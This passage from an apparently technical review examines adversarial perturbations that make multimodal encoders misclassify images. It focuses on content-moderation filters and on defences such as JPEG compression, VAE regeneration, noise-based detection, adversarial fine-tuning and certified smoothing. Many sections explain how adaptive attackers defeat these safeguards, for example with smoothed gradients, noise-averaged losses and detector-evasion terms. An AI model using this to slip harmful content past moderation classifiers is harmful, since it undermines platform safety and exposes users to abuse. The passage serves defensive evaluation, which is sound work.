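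The test has clear limits. PandaGPT, the language model that wrote the descriptions, handled thermal embeddings poorly, so Zhang and colleagues used ImageBind's encoder for ordinary photos for this step. They tried only one target text and asked GPT-4o only whether each description contained anything unsafe. That question is much less precise than a real policy, which might allow a news photo of an armed criminal.

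In their simpler test with the labels "Person" and "Street", every image got the wrong label at a limit of 8/255. An intruder alarm based on those labels would miss all the people and report people who weren't there.

Classifiers also flag a lot of harmless content when no one is attacking them. GPT-4V flagged 43% of the safe images in UnsafeBench's hate category, and Q16 flagged 17%. The researchers found these images by searching for hate-related terms, so the rates would probably be lower for everyday uploads.

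### Newer benchmarks and missing robustness figures

More recent work has focused on whether moderation models follow the policy they are given. A photo of a naked body may be acceptable under a policy for medical teaching but forbidden on a children's site. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,000 combinations of 265 images and 28 policies. Nearly every image is acceptable under some of the policies it is combined with and forbidden under others.

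Besides accuracy and F1, the evaluation included a policy shift score, which is the percentage of case pairs where the model gets both verdicts right. The cases in each pair have the same image and type of risk but opposite correct verdicts. A model that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and random guessing scores about 25.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
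| ShieldGemma 2 (Google) | 50.8 | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0 | 90.1 | not reported |

Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 gave nearly the same verdict on an image regardless of the policy. These errors fit the definition of a decision-relevant collision, because each input is an image plus a policy, and the models treat inputs with different correct answers alike. The comparison is harsh on Llama Guard 4, which Calvi and colleagues list as a model with a fixed set of categories. Song and colleagues trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, for this task, and its accuracy dropped from 86% on policies like those in its training to 70% on new ones. Companies have since released newer versions of the general-purpose models in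 the table.

None of the benchmark's scores measures accuracy under perturbation. The Shieldstral developers' own evaluation doesn't measure it either. It reports an average F1 of 83.8% on three image benchmarks, compared with 77.6% for OmniGuard, the next best model. *SafeVision* (2025), which presents another image moderation model, reports accuracies of 83.6% for naming the type of content and 89.1% for a yes-or-no verdict, both on ordinary test images. The clean scores in UnsafeBench provided little information about robustness, so a buyer can't infer it from any of these scores.

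Even the clean scores are somewhat uncertain, because people disagree about what is unsafe. The three researchers who labelled UnsafeBench reached only moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

### How misses can nearly double while recall barely moves

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people upload 1,000 items that break a policy, and the classifier catches 95% of them and misses 50. Now suppose uploaders perturb 5% of the items, and this hides 90% of the perturbed items the classifier would otherwise have caught.

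- Among the 950 unaltered items, the classifier misses 5%, or 47.5.
- Among the 50 perturbed items, it would have missed 2.5 anyway. The perturbation hides 90% of the other 47.5, or 42.75.

The total is about 93 misses, up from 50, but recall falls only to about 91%. In general, if recall is $R$ without an attack, $a$ is the share of violating items that uploaders perturb, and $q$ is the success rate, recall becomes

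$$R' = R\,(1 - aq)$$

The same attack multiplies misses by a larger factor when the classifier starts with higher recall. If recall starts at 99%, the attack raises misses from 10 to about 55 per 1,000 items the classifier should catch, and recall drops to 94.5%.

The overall figure also doesn't show that recall is under 10% on the items someone chose to perturb. If those are the most harmful uploads, a four-point fall in overall recall greatly understates the damage. An audit might not detect the fall, because with a sample of 200 violating items, the margin of error is about 3 points at 95% recall and about 4 points at 91%.

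False alarms work similarly. Suppose there are also 100,000 harmless uploads, and the classifier flags 1% of them. Reviewers receive 1,000 harmless items along with the 950 violating ones. If someone perturbs 500 harmless items and 90% of those are flagged, the false-alarm rate rises only from 1% to 1.4%, but reviewers get about 450 more harmless items. The share of flagged items that break the policy falls from 49% to 40%.

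### Two filters on one encoder

A platform may run two filters and flag anything that either one flags. If each misses 5% of violating items and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.25%.

That benefit largely disappears under attack if both filters use the same encoder, because both receive the same misleading embedding. If the roughly 43 items that the perturbation hides from one filter in the example above also get past the other, total misses rise from 2.5 to about 45. If the second filter used an unrelated encoder that the perturbation didn't affect, the total would be about 5. Collisions often fail to transfer between unrelated encoders, but an attacker who knows both can try to fool them together.

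Products with different names can use the same encoder. Four of the filters in UnsafeBench, for example, use CLIP. Qu and colleagues built separate perturbations for each filter, so their results don't show how often one image would fool all four.

Separate encoders don't guarantee a second check either. Researchers often combine Q16 with NudeNet, which has a different encoder, but NudeNet covers only sexual content, which Q16 doesn't cover. Together they detect more kinds of content than either does alone, but only one filter checks for each kind.

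Filters can also miss the same items without any attack, because some pictures are hard to classify. In UnsafeBench's hate category, Q16 missed 30.6% of hateful pictures, GPT-4V missed 14.4%, and both missed the same 58. If their errors were independent, both would miss 4.4% of hateful pictures, so 58 shared misses would imply about 1,300 hateful pictures in total. That would be a third of all the unsafe pictures in the collection, and hate is only one of 11 categories, so the errors probably overlapped more than chance would explain.

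### People, account records and file matching

Human review helps because a change too small to see will not make a violent photo look harmless to a person. But reviewers usually see only what a classifier flags or a user reports, so a successful collision can keep a harmful picture from reaching them. Sending them a random sample of unflagged uploads can catch some of these pictures and gives an estimate of the miss rate. Reviewers also make mistakes. In Song and colleagues' benchmark, people who weren't shown the answers were right in 88% to 90% of cases.

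Account records, such as account age, upload rate and past violations, don't depend on the encoder. They are useful against an attacker who searches for a collision by submitting thousands of nearly identical pictures, but they reveal little about one who builds the collision on a public encoder and uploads it once from a new account.

Exact-file matching computes a hash, a code derived from a file's contents, and compares it with the hashes of files that reviewers have banned. With a standard cryptographic hash, an innocent file is extremely unlikely to match by accident. If a perturbed picture gets past the classifier, reviewers can add its hash to the banned ones as soon as someone reports it, which stops identical copies. But any change to the file, including saving it in another format, produces a different hash. File matching also can't recognise a harmful picture that nobody has reported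 yet.

### Whether simpler evasions matter more

Someone who wants to post a forbidden picture may not need a gradient-based attack, because classifiers fail on ordinary pictures often enough that uploading several and seeing which ones stay up could work. The best F1 score for hateful pictures in UnsafeBench was 0.53. *SafeVision* reports that some older classifiers had zero accuracy on kinds of unsafe content missing from their training data. Misleading words in a picture can also change the label a classifier gives it.

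Qu and colleagues found that unsafe pictures in an artistic style, or arranged in a grid, were harder for filters trained only on real photos to classify correctly. In their test of 153 variations of 17 pictures, accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger or the grid finer. The sample is small, but someone could make these changes without knowing anything about the filter.

Unlike such methods, perturbation leaves the picture looking the same to viewers. It also worked on nearly every picture in the tests on CLIP-based filters, while trial and error works only on pictures that a filter happens to misclassify. Perturbation requires technical skill, but one skilled person could write software for many others to use.

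The balance depends largely on how good the classifier already is. Ordinary errors cause $1 - R$ misses per violating item, and perturbation adds $Raq$. The two are equal when

$$a = \frac{1 - R}{Rq}$$

This table assumes a success rate of 90%. Its first row uses Q16's recall on hateful pictures.

| Recall without attack | Ordinary misses per 1,000 | Extra misses if 5% are perturbed | Perturbed share at which they are equal |
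|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 306 | 31 | 49% |
| 95% | 50 | 43 | 5.8% |
| 99% | 10 | 45 | 1.1% |

For a classifier as weak as Q16 is on hateful pictures, ordinary errors cause most misses unless about half of all violating uploads are perturbed, so fixing those errors should come first. For a classifier with 99% recall, perturbation causes most misses once it affects just over 1% of violating uploads.

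Laboratory tests can't show what share of the harmful images that a classifier misses on a real platform were perturbed. An operator can look for signs of perturbation by running the missed images through a second filter with an unrelated encoder. If the second filter confidently flags many of them, perturbation is one possible explanation, although the first filter may just be worse at that kind of content. The operator can run the same comparison on unperturbed harmful images from a trusted source to see how much disagreement to expect from ordinary errors.

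## Defences and how they fail

If a system fails the tests described so far, its owner can clean each image before encoding it, look for signs of tampering, switch to a hardened encoder, or add a defence with a mathematical guarantee. Most of these defences stop attacks designed without knowledge of them. An adaptive test, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it, is much harder to pass. Corrections for hubs act on search scores and do little against a collision with one chosen text.

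### Compressing the image

JPEG compression is the easiest defence to try because most image software already includes it. It divides a picture into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. The rounding removes many small changes, especially in the fine patterns, with little visible effect.

Zhang and colleagues tested compression as a defence against collisions they had built in 200 steps. All of them fooled the undefended classifiers, but compressing the photos before encoding them cut the success rate to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP.

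Rounding also obstructs the attacker's search. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient through the compression step is zero almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation and used it in the search. After real compression, the resulting photos received the chosen label 88% of the time on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP.

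Compression still weakened the attack. On ImageBind, the new photos had an average similarity of 0.40 to the target after compression, compared with 0.77 for ordinary collisions on the unprotected system. That is enough to fool a classifier but, judging by the query-based experiment, not to control an image generator reliably. The new photos were also less effective without compression, where 72% received the chosen label. An attacker who doesn't know whether a system compresses its images would probably still use the new photos, because ordinary collisions almost always fail after compression.

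### Regenerating the image and taking a vote

The defence in *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) redraws the whole picture using a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses a picture into a short code, adds some randomness to the code, and draws a new picture from it. The code preserves the visible content but should have little room for a pattern of tiny changes. The defence draws ten new pictures, runs each through the rest of the system, and keeps the most common answer.

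The test repeats Zhang and colleagues' image-generation experiment using the photos they released, so the attack does not take the defence into account. The table shows how often the independent classifier gave the generated pictures the correct label and how often it gave them the attacker's.

| Cleaning method | Unaltered photos, correct label | Altered photos, correct label | Altered photos, attacker's label |
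|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0% | 62% |
| JPEG | 37% | 25% | 0% |
| Blurring | 29% | 26% | 0% |
| Random shift and tilt | 36% | 32% | 0% |
| VAE, one picture | 43% | 22% | 0% |
| VAE, vote over ten | 46% | 43% | 0% |
| Diffusion model, vote over ten | 45% | 34% | 0% |

Every method removed the attacker's label, so the VAE has no advantage over JPEG there, but the methods differ in how often they recover the correct label. A single picture from the VAE did slightly worse than JPEG and clearly worse than a random shift and tilt, so the defence's lead comes from the vote. Akbarian and colleagues don't report a vote over ten randomly tilted copies, which would be a fairer comparison and need less computation. The gain on unaltered photos, from 42% to 46%, could easily be chance if the test had about 100 photos, as Zhang and colleagues' did.

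The paper also states that cleaning raises the altered photos' similarity to the correct text from 0.11 to 0.82. But unaltered photos score exactly 1 on this measure, while photos and their correct labels average only 0.29 on ImageBind, so the measure must be similarity to the original photo's embedding. The increase shows that cleaning restores most of the original embedding, but not that it brings the photo unusually close to its label.

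The VAE adds about 0.3 seconds to an image-generation pipeline that takes 18 seconds. A search index only has to embed each photo, and one pass through ImageBind took 0.12 seconds in Zhifang Zhang and colleagues' measurements, so the same defence could more than triple the index's running time.

Akbarian and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the VAE and runs the search through it. They counted a run as successful if the similarity to the target reached 0.8 within 3,000 steps. No run succeeded, and most ended below 0.19. Without the VAE, runs generally reached 0.8 in under 1,000 steps. The 0.8 threshold is strict, since attacks on the undefended system began to work at 0.52 on average, but 0.19 is well below that level too.

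How much this result shows depends on the strength of the attack. Akbarian and colleagues explain it partly by saying that the VAE "disrupts the gradient flow", but collisions can still exist when the gradient is disrupted. JPEG compression also disrupts the gradient, and an attacker can get around that by substituting a smooth approximation. The paper doesn't report trying the usual workarounds, such as averaging the gradient over many random codes, or running the VAE to compute the loss but ignoring it when computing the gradient. Elsewhere it describes its setting as black-box, with an attacker who cannot optimise through the VAE. The defence has passed one adaptive test of modest strength, which most cleaning methods have not. Zhang and colleagues point out that Defense-GAN, an older method that also redraws each input, has results only for small pictures of handwritten digits.

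### Comparing an image with altered copies

An owner can also decide whether to trust an image by mirroring or compressing a copy and checking how far the embedding moves. Constructed collisions tend to be fragile, so their embeddings move much further than those of ordinary photos. Across the six kinds of alteration that Zhang and colleagues tried on ImageBind, ordinary photos had an average similarity of 0.88 to their altered copies, compared with 0.37 for photos with standard collisions. Photos with collisions built to resist JPEG compression averaged 0.78, close enough to ordinary photos that Zhang and colleagues consider this defence beaten too.

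That verdict partly depends on averaging the six alterations. The next table gives averages and standard deviations from their measurements. The last column is an estimate of how many JPEG-resistant photos a detector would catch if its threshold wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary photos. The estimate assumes the similarities follow bell curves.

| Altered copy | Ordinary photos | Ordinary collisions | JPEG-resistant collisions | JPEG-resistant caught |
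|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.37 ± 0.14 | 0.78 ± 0.09 | 44% |
| Recoloured | 0.89 ± 0.07 | 0.50 ± 0.19 | 0.82 ± 0.10 | 31% |
| Mirrored | 0.97 ± 0.05 | 0.40 ± 0.09 | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 62% |
| Compressed | 0.88 ± 0.04 | 0.23 ± 0.07 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 85% |

Comparing a photo's embedding with that of its compressed copy is the most effective defence, even against adversarial photos designed to survive compression. The classifier still gives the compressed copies the attacker's chosen label, but compression moves the embeddings of these photos noticeably further than those of ordinary photos.

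The 85% is probably optimistic, because these photos were built to withstand compression but not to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could add a loss term that penalises distance between the photo's embedding and those of its copies. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, so we don't know how well the detector would work against such an attacker.

False alarms also limit the method. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a site that receives a million photos a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them, far too many for people to review. With the threshold set for a 1% rate, comparing each photo with a compressed copy would catch about 75% of the JPEG-resistant photos and still flag 10,000 ordinary ones.

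The VAE might make a better detector than JPEG. Akbarian and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.93 between ordinary photos and their regenerated versions (standard deviation 0.02), compared with 0.15 for altered photos. They didn't propose the VAE as a detector or test it on photos built to survive regeneration.

### Adding noise and checking the label

Salman, Shams and colleagues (2024), in *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models*, use an even simpler detector. They classify a photo, add random noise to every pixel, and classify it again. If the label changes, they conclude that somebody has modified the photo.

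The test used ImageBind and Imagenette, a set of ImageNet photos from ten easily distinguished classes. The modified photos' embeddings matched the embedding of a typical photo from another class.

| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | 50% | 64% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |

The test made no errors over a wide range of noise levels. Below that range, it detects nothing because every photo keeps its label, and above it, ordinary photos lose their labels too.

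A linear approximation of the encoder helps to explain why. For two labels with text embeddings $t_0$ and $t_1$, let $m$ be the margin by which the photo's current label leads. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ turns the margin into a random quantity with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma s$, where $s = \|J^{\top}(t_0-t_1)\|$ and $J$ again describes how each entry of the embedding responds to each pixel value. The probability that the label changes is then

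$$P(\text{change}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Ordinary photos kept their labels up to a noise level of 0.3, but most modified photos lost theirs at 0.03, so $m/s$ must be roughly ten times smaller for modified photos. Their margins were not small, because the classifier assigned the false labels with high confidence. The more likely reason is a large $s$, meaning that the embedding changes very steeply around a modified photo. Salman and colleagues did find that $J$ differs markedly between original and modified photos, but they leave the mechanism open.

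An attacker could try to evade the detector by averaging the loss over many noisy copies at each step, which would favour photos that keep the false label under noise. This would probably require larger changes, since a noise level of 0.04 is about 10/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the original attack changed most pixels far less. Salman and colleagues don't report testing this. False alarms are also easier to avoid on Imagenette, because ImageBind labels over 99% of its photos correctly. With 1,000 labels, many ordinary photos have a second label that scores almost as high as the first, so mild noise would change their label. Salman and colleagues recommend the same detector in their work on toxic phrases, but give no detection rates for the photos in that work.

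### Fine-tuning the encoder

Adversarial fine-tuning tackles the sensitivity itself. FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024, starts with CLIP's image encoder $f_0$ and trains a copy $f_\theta$ to keep the embeddings of altered photos near the original ones. In symbols, the training looks for

$$\min_\theta \sum_x \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\| f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_0(x) \right\|^2$$

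The inner maximization is an attack that searches for the change $\delta$, within the perturbation limit $\epsilon$, that moves the embedding furthest from its original position. The outer step adjusts the weights so that even this change moves the embedding only a little. The original encoder supplies the targets, so training needs no labels, and components built for that encoder should keep working. TeCoA, a 2023 method, does need labels and trains against a fixed set of label texts.

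In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) put both encoders into the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 and attacked it with FOA-Attack, a stronger relative of M-Attack, at a limit of 16/255. The attacker had full access to the hardened encoders, so this is an adaptive test. The table covers 500 photos from ten classes and 100 science questions about pictures. The last two rows add smoothing, which the next subsection explains.

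| Encoder | Clean photos, correct | Clean questions, correct | Attacked photos, correct | Attacked photos, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.4% | 54% | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| FARE | 93.4% | 49% | 24.8% | 39.8% |
| TeCoA | 88.2% | 38% | 29.0% | 20.0% |
| Original, smoothed | 92.4% | 54% | 87.2% | 0.2% |
| FARE, smoothed | 93.4% | 50% | 66.2% | 1.0% |

FARE halved the attacker's success rate and TeCoA cut it by three quarters, but both models still mislabelled most of the attacked photos. Under M-Attack, however, the model with FARE labelled 55% of the photos correctly, more than twice as many as under FOA-Attack. Both defences are trained on changes up to a particular limit, so a fair evaluation would also include that limit, but these tests used only 16/255 and 32/255.

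Zhang and colleagues had predicted that adversarially trained embeddings would make later tasks significantly less accurate, because some tasks depend on small differences between embeddings. The results only partly support this. FARE lost no accuracy on ten easy classes. On 100 questions it lost five points, which could be chance, while TeCoA lost sixteen, which is probably too many to be chance.

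Embedding similarity was a poor guide to how well these defences work. In a captioning test under FOA-Attack, the features from TeCoA kept an average similarity of 0.67 to their clean versions, but only 21% of the captions were accurate. With the smoothed original encoder, similarity was lower (0.59), but 65% of the captions were accurate. Xia and colleagues suggest that adversarial training moves the features into regions unfamiliar to the language model. Their measure also favours the original encoder, because it counts a caption as accurate if it resembles the original LLaVA's caption for the clean photo.

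These defences protect only the image encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to CLIP's text encoder. Its method, LEAF, makes small edits to a text and trains the encoder to keep the edited text's embedding near the original's. Finding the worst edit is slow because letters, unlike pixels, have no gradient to follow, so LEAF uses an attack that processes a whole training batch in parallel. The paper combines the new text encoder with FARE's image encoder and reports high accuracy under attacks on either input, with little loss on clean data in several tasks.

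LEAF addresses small edits to a meaningful text, so it offers no obvious protection against a meaningless hub text assembled token by token. It also makes texts easier to reconstruct from their embeddings. Abad Rocamora and colleagues count this as a benefit for interpretability, but it is a privacy risk for anyone who stores embeddings of private messages.

Wording is another weak point, because attacks on search work much better when they target many captions at once. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) describes SAFT, which trains the image encoder against several descriptions of each class instead of one fixed label. The experiments fine-tune CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and evaluate it on 16 datasets, most of them unseen in training. That design suits a system whose labels may change after training.

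### Certified bounds on embeddings

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can move the output by more than a stated amount, whatever method the attacker uses. Zhang and colleagues objected that such proofs existed for particular classifiers and did not carry over to encoders that serve many tasks. Xia and colleagues have since offered such a proof for the embedding itself.

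Their method, feature-space smoothing, adds random noise to an image many times, embeds every noisy copy, and averages the embeddings. If $\eta$ is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value and $f$ gives embeddings of length 1, the smoothed encoder is $\hat f(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+\eta)]$. The strength of the guarantee depends on how well the original encoder tolerates noise, which this score measures on a scale from 0 to 1:

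$$\hat S(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(f(x+\eta), f(x)\right)\right]\right)$$

For every altered image $x'$ whose total change $\|x'-x\|_2$ is at most $\epsilon$, the theorem then guarantees

$$\cos\left(\hat f(x'), f(x)\right) \ge 2\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S(x)) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

As before, distance combines the changes to all the pixels rather than taking the largest change to any one. The proof works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, so any average over them can only change gradually. $\Phi^{-1}$ of the average score changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance.

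Suppose a photo's noisy copies have an average similarity of 0.9 to the original, so $\hat S = 0.95$ and $\Phi^{-1}(\hat S) = 1.645$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the guaranteed similarity is 0.9 with no change, 0.75 with a total change of 0.25, and 0.48 with a total change of 0.5.

Ordinary encoders tolerate noise badly, so Xia and colleagues put a small denoising network before the encoder and a correcting network after it, without changing the encoder's weights. At $\sigma = 0.5$, this raised the average size of change for which similarity is guaranteed to stay above 0.5 from 0.10 to 0.46 for CLIP and from 0.13 to 0.51 for SigLIP 2.

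These are very small changes. Altering all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 picture by 1/255 gives a total change of

$$\frac{\sqrt{150{,}528}}{255} \approx 1.5$$

The guarantee for CLIP extends to less than a third of that, so it would not have covered even the smallest perturbation limit in Zhang and colleagues' attacks on ImageBind.

A guaranteed similarity of 0.5 to the clean embedding is also less reassuring than it sounds. If the clean photo has similarity $a$ to the attacker's target text and the guarantee is $\gamma$, the altered photo's similarity to the target can be as high as

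$$\gamma a + \sqrt{(1-\gamma^2)(1-a^2)}$$

With ImageBind's average of 0.09 for unrelated pairs and $\gamma = 0.5$, this is 0.91, far above the matched-pair similarity of 0.29. To rule out a near collision, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.98, and the smoothed encoder can't promise that unless noisy copies of a clean photo already have an average similarity above 0.98. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty, which comes from the loose alignment of true pairs. (Closing the modality gap might raise the matched-pair similarity, but it can also crowd predictions onto a few labels.)

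Guarantees about a decision can be stronger, because an embedding may move a long way without crossing the boundary between two labels. If the winning label leads a rival by margin $m$ and the two label embeddings have similarity $\rho$, the label is safe from that rival as long as the altered embedding's similarity to the clean one stays above

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{m^2}{2(1-\rho)}}$$

For a zero-shot classifier with a margin of 0.05 and $\rho = 0.8$, the threshold is 0.997, which is too strict to be useful. Xia and colleagues did better with a classifier trained on 50 ImageNet classes, where the margins are wide. With CLIP, 79% of photos were correctly labelled and guaranteed against total changes of 0.25, and 50% against total changes of 1.0. Standard randomised smoothing, which certifies a single classifier, gave almost the same figures, so the advantage of the new method is that one smoothed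 encoder can serve several tasks.

The guarantees nearly disappear in search, where a correct caption must outrank similar ones. The table shows how often SigLIP 2 ranked a correct MS-COCO caption first with a guarantee. Without smoothing, it ranked a correct caption first for 67.7% of photos.

| Noise level | No change | Total change up to 0.125 | Total change up to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 65.4% | 32.4% | 29.2% |
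| 0.25 | 60.1% | 27.3% | 20.6% |
| 0.5 | 43.9% | 13.0% | 10.5% |

More noise should allow for larger changes, but here it blurs the captions' small differences and reduces every column.

The smoothed LLaVA in the earlier table labelled 87% of attacked photos correctly, far more than these proofs guarantee. The proofs don't explain this accuracy, since a change of 16/255 lies far outside the certified range. They also apply to an exact average over all possible noise, while the tested model averaged only eight noisy copies. Using eight copies raised the time per image from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds, and using 64 took about 4 seconds.

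The 87% therefore depends on how strong the attack was. Xia and colleagues gave the attacker access to the encoder and both added networks, but ran the attacks in their original configurations and don't mention averaging gradients over the noise. The attack in another of their tests may also have been too weak. As they increased the permitted total change from 0.5 to 16, smoothed CLIP's classification accuracy stayed at about 86%, even though the share of embeddings that remained near their clean versions fell from 100% to under 1%. That attack only pushed embeddings away from their starting points, not towards another class. FOA-Attack did at least become more effective with a larger limit. When the limit rose from 16/255 to 32/255, the smoothed LLaVA's accuracy fell to 35%.

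Neither kind of bound covers a complete vision-language model. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that certification applies most naturally to single perception components, and that it remains difficult to give guarantees for how a model combines its inputs, generates text or follows instructions.

### Whether any pixel distance separates harmless from meaningful changes

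Every guarantee depends on a definition of a small change, but a change that is small in pixels can still alter an image's meaning. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that this forces a trade-off on image classifiers. A defence that covers only tiny changes leaves the classifier open to slightly larger ones, while a defence that covers large changes also makes it ignore some that alter what the picture shows. This second fault, called excessive invariance, creates new collisions because the classifier treats pictures of different things as the same.

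Zhang and colleagues use counterexamples to extend the argument to shared representations. In one, changing pixel values by more than 0.3 (about 77/255) leaves a picture looking much the same. In another, a change of less than 0.3 produces a visibly different picture. A limit of 0.3 would therefore rule out the first change but allow the second.

Similar cases are easy to construct. Adding 0.2 to every pixel value in a street photo brightens it but leaves the street the same. In a foggy scene, a pedestrian may differ from the background by only 0.05. Painting over the pedestrian is then a smaller change than 16/255 (about 0.06), so an encoder that ignored all changes up to that limit could not distinguish an empty road from an occupied one. The problem is probably worst for low-contrast pictures such as thermal images and X-rays.

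By this argument, no single limit can protect against every harmless-looking change while preserving every meaningful one, but protection within a small limit can still help. Few photos change their meaning when every pixel value moves by at most 4/255, yet such changes gave attackers complete success against ImageBind. An encoder with reliable protection up to 4/255 would force attackers to make larger changes, which people and detectors are more likely to notice. It would not protect against a sticky note with a misleading word, and no limit on pixel distance is likely to.

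An owner can test a hardened encoder for excessive invariance with CLIP-blind pairs, such as a dog facing left and a dog facing right. If it confuses more of these pairs than the original encoder did, it has gained some of its robustness by ignoring real differences. This would not show up in Xia and colleagues' accuracy figures, because ten easy classes contain few such pairs.

### What a defence report must contain

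Suppose a vendor claims that a cleaning step cuts attack success from 100% to 2%. JPEG achieved nearly the same on ImageBind before anyone optimised against it, so the claim says little without an account of the attack. To be credible, the report needs at least these things:

- It describes an attacker who knows every part of the defence. For each step that rounds values or adds randomness, it explains how the attack obtained a useful gradient.
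- It gives results for several perturbation limits, up to one at which the attack nearly always succeeds. With no limit at all, the attacker can replace the photo with a picture of the target, so an attack that still fails at very large limits is broken.
- It counts wrong decisions by the system, separately for the attacker's label and any other wrong label, and does not rely on embedding similarity.
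- It includes clean accuracy on the owner's own tasks, the false-alarm rate if the defence rejects images, and the results on pairs that differ in a small but important detail.
- It states how many images the test used and counts an image as protected only if it withstood every attack in the test.
- If it claims a guarantee, it converts the certified distance into an average change per pixel and says how many noisy copies the deployed system uses.

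The altered images and the code should be available too, because the most convincing attacks on a defence often come from people who didn't design it.

If a vendor can't supply an adaptive test, an owner with the encoder's weights can run a basic one. The tester runs the usual search for a chosen text, with the defence inserted before the encoder. At each step, the tester cleans the current photo, embeds the result and computes the loss. To compute the gradient, the tester treats the cleaning step as returning the photo unchanged, which is a reasonable approximation because a cleaned photo looks almost the same as its input. If the defence is random, the tester averages the gradient over about ten draws.

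An attack with 200 steps and ten draws per step needs 2,000 passes through the encoder, which would take about four minutes per photo at the speed measured for ImageBind, plus the time for cleaning. A hundred photos would take around seven hours on one processor. If this simple attack succeeds often, the owner can reject the defence. If it fails, a specialist should try to break the defence before the owner relies on it.
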